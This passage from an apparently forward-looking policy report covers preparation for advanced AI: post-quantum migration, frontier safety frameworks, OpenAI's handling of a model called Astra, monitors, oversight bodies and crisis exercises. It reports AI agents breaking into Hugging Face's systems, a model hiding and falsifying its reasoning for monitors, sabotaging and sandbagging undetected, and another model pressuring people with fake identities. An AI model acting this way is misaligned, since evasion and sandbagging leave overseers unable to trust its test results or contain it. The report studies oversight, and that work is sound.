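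The date then seemed to move closer. In April 2026 the internet company Cloudflare moved its target for finishing the migration up to 2029, citing research by Google and a firm called Oratomic. On June 22 President Trump signed an order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, that gave every agency 30 days to name someone to lead its migration. It required agencies to protect the encryption keys of their most important systems by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, by the end of 2031. NIST must finish a pilot on its own systems by the end of 2027.

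Two days later Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, gave agencies 120 days to submit plans and set out five phases. The memorandum keeps the 2035 deadline for less important systems, although some news reports said that the order had moved the deadline for the whole federal transition to 2030. It also requires *cryptographic agility*, which means building systems so that engineers can swap encryption methods with little disruption. Vought justifies this as protection against "any future cryptographic vulnerability" as well as quantum computers.

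Companies were ahead of the government on part of the work. Goldberg and Voci report in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* that by mid-2026 more than two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption, but the change to post-quantum signatures had barely begun. They also warn that the order never defined "transition". This matters because if a system supports the new method but still accepts the old one, an attacker may be able to force it back to the old one. Something similar happened with an earlier web security standard, which many servers kept switched on for compatibility after researchers had found how to break it.

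### The findings of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Eight companies supported the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

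Three days later, Anthropic (2026) explained in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The faults lie in the underlying mathematics, and the companies' account does not involve a quantum computer. NIST's new standards rely on different principles and are not affected. Both companies are moving up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. They have not named the affected methods or said how they found the faults.

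A plan for one threat had become the main defence against another. If NIST had waited for proof that a quantum computer was close, agencies would have had no tested standard to switch to. A competition that started in December 2026 and lasted as long as the first would end in late 2034, though AI might now shorten the work. Agencies had also named their migration leads that summer and begun to list where they used the old methods. They need those lists whatever makes the old methods unsafe.

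Luck also played a part, because the replacements happen to avoid the mathematics in which the models found faults. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published separate AI-found results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's three standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company saw no practical way to break those standards but was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The third standard uses different mathematics but covers only signatures. Vought's memorandum mentions HQC, a possible alternative for exchanging keys, only among methods that NIST might recommend later. If researchers find a serious attack on lattices, the ability to change methods quickly will matter more than which methods were chosen in 2024.

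Governments' decision to put encryption before signatures may also suit the new threat less well. They chose this order because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a capable quantum computer, but cannot use one to forge signatures until then. A weakness that ordinary computers can exploit could let someone forge signatures much sooner. The companies have not said which methods are affected, so outsiders cannot tell whether agencies should now reverse the order.

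The officials who watched for this danger mostly tracked quantum hardware, and they could not have learned of the threat from AI by measuring it. Some preparations still helped because they addressed the loss of the old encryption, whatever caused it. A minister could design the income scheme the same way, by tying payments to a sudden fall in earnings without requiring claimants to prove that AI took their jobs. The scheme would then also work in a financial crisis.

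### Comparing the cases

| | Year 2000 | Pandemic, Britain | Kodak | Encryption, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1958; widely known from 1993 | Risk register from 2008; exercise in 2016 | 1975 camera; 1981 study | 1994 proof; 2016 report |
| Date | Exact | Unknown | "Roughly ten years"; nearer 20 | Disputed |
| Who was responsible | Named federal head from 1998; company boards | Many bodies | A series of chief executives | No single leader in 2024; named leads from 2026 |
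| Spending | About $100 billion in the US | Included £424 million on one influenza drug | About $5 billion on digital research by the early 1990s | $7.1 billion estimated for priority civilian systems |
| Rehearsal | Trading tests and power drills | Influenza that had already spread | Product launches | Pilot due by end of 2027 |
| Result | Few serious failures | Found "ill prepared" | Bankruptcy in 2012 | Standards ready; migration unfinished |

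In all four cases, a warning achieved little by itself. Bemer, the Cygnus evaluators, Barabba and Shor were all broadly right, but institutions took years to do enough, if they ever did. Work on the year 2000 problem and on encryption sped up after someone set a deadline, named the people responsible and checked on their progress. The encryption deadlines are especially relevant to AGI because officials chose 2030 and 2031 without knowing when a quantum computer could break current encryption. A government can therefore set deadlines for its staff without knowing when a threat will arrive.

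The cases also show which preparations kept their value when events took an unexpected form. Britain's draft emergency law, New York's backup networks, Fujifilm's chemistry and the lists of old encryption all proved useful for something their makers had not planned, whereas Tamiflu and Advantix were useful only if the future closely resembled the plan.

Four cases are too few to show how often preparation succeeds. If the year 2000 problem and encryption count as successes and the other two as failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 93 percent, even assuming the cases are a random sample. They are far from random, because people remember Kodak for its collapse and few histories cover firms that prepared for a technology that never came.

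Knowing what happened also changes how people read a warning. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told that one outcome had happened rated it more likely than people who had not been told, even when asked to judge as if they did not know. The Cygnus report now looks prophetic, but in 2017 it was one of many funding requests to ministers. If an influenza pandemic had come first, an inquiry might have praised the Tamiflu stockpile and criticised officials for wasting time on coronaviruses.

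Some warnings that persuaded a government turned out to be wrong. After an outbreak of swine influenza at an American army base in early 1976, President Ford ordered a programme to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people had the injection before officials stopped in December, because some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness, and the pandemic never arrived. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Their main criticism was that officials decided to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time, when they could have manufactured it at once, stored it, and waited for the disease to spread before injecting anyone. They did not think officials had been foolish to prepare.

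## What governments and AI companies have prepared

By December 2026 most leading AI companies and several governments had published plans for advanced AI. Some already change what people do at work, while others are mainly announcements. A plan is more likely to work if it has a named owner, money, the legal authority to act and a trigger chosen in advance, and if it has been rehearsed. No plan published so far seems to meet all five conditions. The companies have the most detailed triggers, but they mostly judge for themselves whether a model has reached them. The European Union has the strongest legal powers.

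### Frontier safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, in which each company lists dangerous things a future model might be able to do and commits to specific safeguards once a model can do them. A company doesn't have to know whether AI will first be able to run a major cyberattack in 2026 or 2030, as long as it tests each new model and has already decided what to do with one that can.

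OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It is meant for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each ability has a High threshold and a Critical one. These are the thresholds for cyberattacks:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
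|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Secure the model, and have safeguards in place before releasing it or using it widely inside the company |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

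OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can ask for deeper tests and recommends what to do. Top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The threshold most relevant to AGI is the Critical level for AI research. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Under the second test, if progress runs at five times the 2024 pace and OpenAI needs three months to confirm it, its models will have advanced by 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before the halt begins. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast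 as before, which is well short of this threshold, although the estimate used a different baseline.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is reasonable for a single company, since holding back achieves less once a similarly dangerous model is already available. But if every company adopts such a clause, the least careful one will have a lot of influence over the others' safeguards.

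Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. It dropped a commitment not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors had made no such commitment.

### How OpenAI applied its framework to Astra

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test in the summer of 2026, after some of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Engineers immediately paused using frontier models in research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet. They then let the jobs restart one by one under stricter controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

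A second problem followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had concluded this the night before.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
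| August 18 | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted that run |
| September 1 | Placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI acted on suspicion without waiting for proof, which is the right way to use a trigger when tests are imperfect. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

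OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that check the models' internal activity, reasoning and actions during training and testing. The monitors add roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models they check. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run only about 83 percent (1 / 1.2) as much of this training and testing as before.

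Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development is harder to judge. The company continued the Astra training and evaluations that met its new controls, and paused the rest. Read strictly, the framework required all development to stop, because OpenAI had no Critical standard when it first suspected that Astra was at that level. On a looser reading, the halt lasts only until the company has "specified" a standard, and it was already doing so on August 7. It also didn't formally place Astra at the Critical level until September 1. Both readings fit the wording, and OpenAI itself wrote the rule, set the standard that would end the halt, and judged that Astra met it.

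The framework also depended on a guess about timing. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, the company still described the update as future work, so it was improvising the most important part of its plan when it needed it. The two-week pause in training, the most drastic step of the summer, was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas the framework's thresholds are supposed to trigger action before anything goes wrong.

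### What the safeguards achieved

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be roughly 59 percent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers for detecting abuse and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

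OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected, and it could also do badly on a test on purpose without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules overall. But every threshold in the framework depends on test scores, so a model that can hide its ability could score below a threshold it has passed. The framework suggests assuming the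 highest score the model might plausibly have achieved, though nobody yet knows how to calculate that reliably.

Monitoring also takes time. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. By November the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Training is now offline, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because most of the delay, which could last an hour, came before anyone gave an order.

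### The Preparedness team

OpenAI may have reorganised the people responsible for this work just before they were most needed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, about a week before the first Astra announcement. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

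The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle different risks. Constantin sees a danger in this because no single team has an overview of all the risks. Jain presumably does, so a named person is still responsible for the work, but one executive may have less time than a team to notice a risk that spans several areas. The break-in at Hugging Face was such a risk, since it involved both hacking ability and models exceeding their instructions.

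### Outside checks on the companies

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. The largest AI company had annual revenue of about $65 billion in September, or roughly $1 million every eight minutes. The law still matters because companies can now be taken to court for breaking promises that used to be voluntary. But it also gives them a reason to loosen the wording, since vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones.

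Independent experts can find problems that a court would miss. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training and mainly because the models were not capable enough, a reason that will stop applying as they improve.

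METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A few weeks later, on November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover secure work on site, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This could be much better than self-assessment, but OpenAI can end the pilot. A law could give assessors a right of entry, like the one many countries give nuclear inspectors.

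### Models that companies may never release

Many people who work on the strongest models doubt that the safeguards are adequate. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought these models could be released safely. Some believed the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

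OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of employees agree. Some details fit what the companies have published. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors, which is a more serious form of the weakness OpenAI found in Astra.

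One option under debate is for AI companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only what the models produce. That would protect the public from criminals who might misuse the models, but not from a model that escapes, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Governments would also know less about the models. A minister waiting for a product launch to signal that AGI is near might never see one, and a law triggered by a model's release might never apply.

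### The companies' plans for "the day after"

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also privately worked through scenarios for a public revolt after a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months, or between April and October 2027.

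OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

As Curi describes it, the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress. Company executives think that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The plan is shrewd because a legislature in a hurry is likely to use whatever draft exists. Britain passed its emergency Covid-19 law within a week because officials had a draft ready. If AI companies have written the only draft, it will probably suit them. A government could prepare cheaply by having a few lawyers write an alternative, which would take months.

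The account includes nothing about helping to restore water or electricity. The companies may have such plans, but their public commitments mostly concern what they will do with their own models, and they have little control over other people's. No American company's framework would have stopped the hacker Curi describes, who allegedly used tools built on freely available Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers.

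### Government bodies

President Trump announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure.

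It therefore has a named person in charge and a list of people to consult. A president can create a task force alone but needs Congress to give it new legal powers. Clayton's main job is to coordinate the intelligence agencies, which do not regulate American companies. His position could still be useful, because those agencies may learn about a foreign AI project, or a theft from an American one, before anyone else in government. After two months, it is too early to judge the task force by its results.

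The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for the United States government. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its present name in June 2025. In August 2024, it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a small fraction of what a leading company spends on training one model.

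Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with a budget of about £66 million a year. It too was set up without legal powers and depends on companies to give it access. It has still produced information a minister could act on. In the summer of 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to pressure people to approve malicious changes to shared software. The institute shows that a government can quickly build a respected testing team without a law, but a company that dislikes the team's findings can stop cooperating.

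The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks if it uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model. The law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, so the developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. On August 2, 2026, five days before OpenAI's first Astra announcement, the Commission gained the power to demand information, test models, order their withdrawal from the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion, nearly two thousand times the maximum for one violation in California.

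One advantage of the EU's trigger is that a company can hardly dispute how much computation it used. But computation is a crude measure of capability, since better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less of it. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

| Body | Owner | Money | Legal authority | Trigger |
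|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | None announced | None of its own | None known |
| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Voluntary agreements | None known |
| AI Security Institute | UK technology department | About £66 million a year | Voluntary access | None known |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | More than 100 staff | Tests, withdrawal, fines | 10²⁵ calculations in training |

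A country with both a team like Britain's and powers like Europe's could have the independent testing capacity that many US national security practitioners said their government lacked.

The United States briefly had a trigger backed by law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report any training run above 10²⁶ calculations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president can write an executive order in weeks and a successor can revoke it as quickly, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass its law and would need a new law to repeal it.

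In February 2025, China added AI security to its national emergency plan, which also covers disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics. Existing emergency officials would therefore have some responsibility in an AI crisis, but the plan has little detail on what they should do.

### Crisis exercises

A tabletop exercise is a cheap way to find out whether a plan would work. Players take the roles of officials or executives, hear that something has gone wrong, and have a few hours to agree on a response.

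RAND's Day After exercises, named after a format it developed for nuclear crises in the 1990s, put players in the position of the president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes a game in which cyberattacks hit American infrastructure and nobody knows at first whether the attacker is a foreign government, terrorists, or AI agents that have escaped human control. Players found it hard to choose a response until they knew who was responsible, because the options for each attacker are so different. Threatening retaliation might deter a government but would not deter escaped AI agents. If AI agents are responsible, the United States might even need help from China, which players would be reluctant to request while they suspected China of the attack.

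The exercises pointed to gaps in three areas: analysing an AI-driven attack quickly, keeping infrastructure working during one, and setting up plans and lines of communication beforehand. Closing these gaps would also help against ordinary cyberattacks, so it would be useful no matter when AGI arrives.

*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game about the years before a crisis. Teams play governments and AI companies, choose what to research, and make deals or try to sabotage one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. Players often raced in ways that made everyone less safe. They also often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team that could steal a rival's model did not need to develop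 its own.

The best American example of exercises with a practical result is a more modest pair that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held in 2024 on attacks involving AI systems. About 150 people from government, industry and abroad took part. CISA used the results to write a guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such attacks. Sharing is voluntary, but staff at companies and agencies now have a procedure to follow.

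Games can reveal gaps in a government's preparations. If the players can't work out who has the authority to disconnect a data centre, the real government has that gap too, however unlikely the scenario. But games are poor evidence of what will happen. If players start a conflict in seven games out of ten, that doesn't make the real chance 70 percent, because the designers chose the rules, the players risk nothing, and someone playing a president may behave differently from a real one. The same designers ran all 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, so some recurring patterns may come from the game itself. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so anyone who treats the scenario and the exercises as separate evidence is partly counting the same thing twice.

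An exercise's starting point also limits what it can test. Britain's Exercise Cygnus began too late for anyone to practise containing the disease. A game that begins the day after an AI attack likewise gives officials no practice at preventing it. They also need to rehearse an earlier and more awkward moment, such as the night of August 6, when a company had just decided that it could not rule out a Critical model and nobody had been hurt. They would have to decide whom the company should call, what evidence to ask for, and whether they could stop the training if the company would not.

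### Proposals and the dates they depend on

Governments and campaigners have proposed much more than anyone has built. Some of the proposals work only if AGI arrives at a particular time.

*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, published jointly by the Centre for Future Generations and RAND Europe, recommends that the president of the European Commission order a report on preparing for AGI. Ordering one would cost little and make someone responsible for the work. But Mario Draghi needed a year for his report on Europe's competitiveness, and Sauli Niinistö needed about seven months for his on civil and military preparedness. If the Commission ordered a report in January 2027, received it a year later and immediately proposed a law that took as long as the AI Act to become enforceable, it could enforce that law from about spring 2033. That is before the dates most surveyed experts give for AGI,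 but slightly after the national security practitioners' median of 2032. The report would therefore need to separate steps that officials can take at once, such as hiring testers, from those that require a law.

The AI Futures Project's call for an industry-wide pause depends on its much earlier forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that forecast is right, a European law from 2033 would come too late, and a pause is one of the few measures that could take effect in time. If AI reaches that level ten years later, a pause that starts now would delay useful products and might collapse before the danger arrives, leaving people less willing to try another. Supporters could reduce these risks by setting an end date or tying the pause to a threshold. OpenAI's experience in the summer shows that one company can pause part of its training within days, but an industry-wide pause would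 require rivals to check on one another, which nobody has rehearsed.

Mills reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Proposals in Congress include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development and a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced models. Curi reports that the kill switch has support from both parties and some companies.

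| Proposal | Date it depends on | If AGI comes earlier | If AGI comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU preparedness report, then a law | Mid-2030s or later | Only the quick steps help | Works as intended |
| Industry-wide pause | 2027 | Too late | Costly, and may not last |
| Kill switch | None | Helps if companies have already built it | Needs regular testing |
| Laws drafted for use after a disaster | A disaster in 2027 | Helps if the draft is ready | Costs little to keep up to date |

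The kill switch and the draft laws depend least on when AGI arrives, but each has a weakness. A kill switch can stop a model on its developer's own computers, which OpenAI says it can do in 35 seconds, but not a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. The draft laws could apply to everyone within a country's borders, but they would take effect only after a first disaster.
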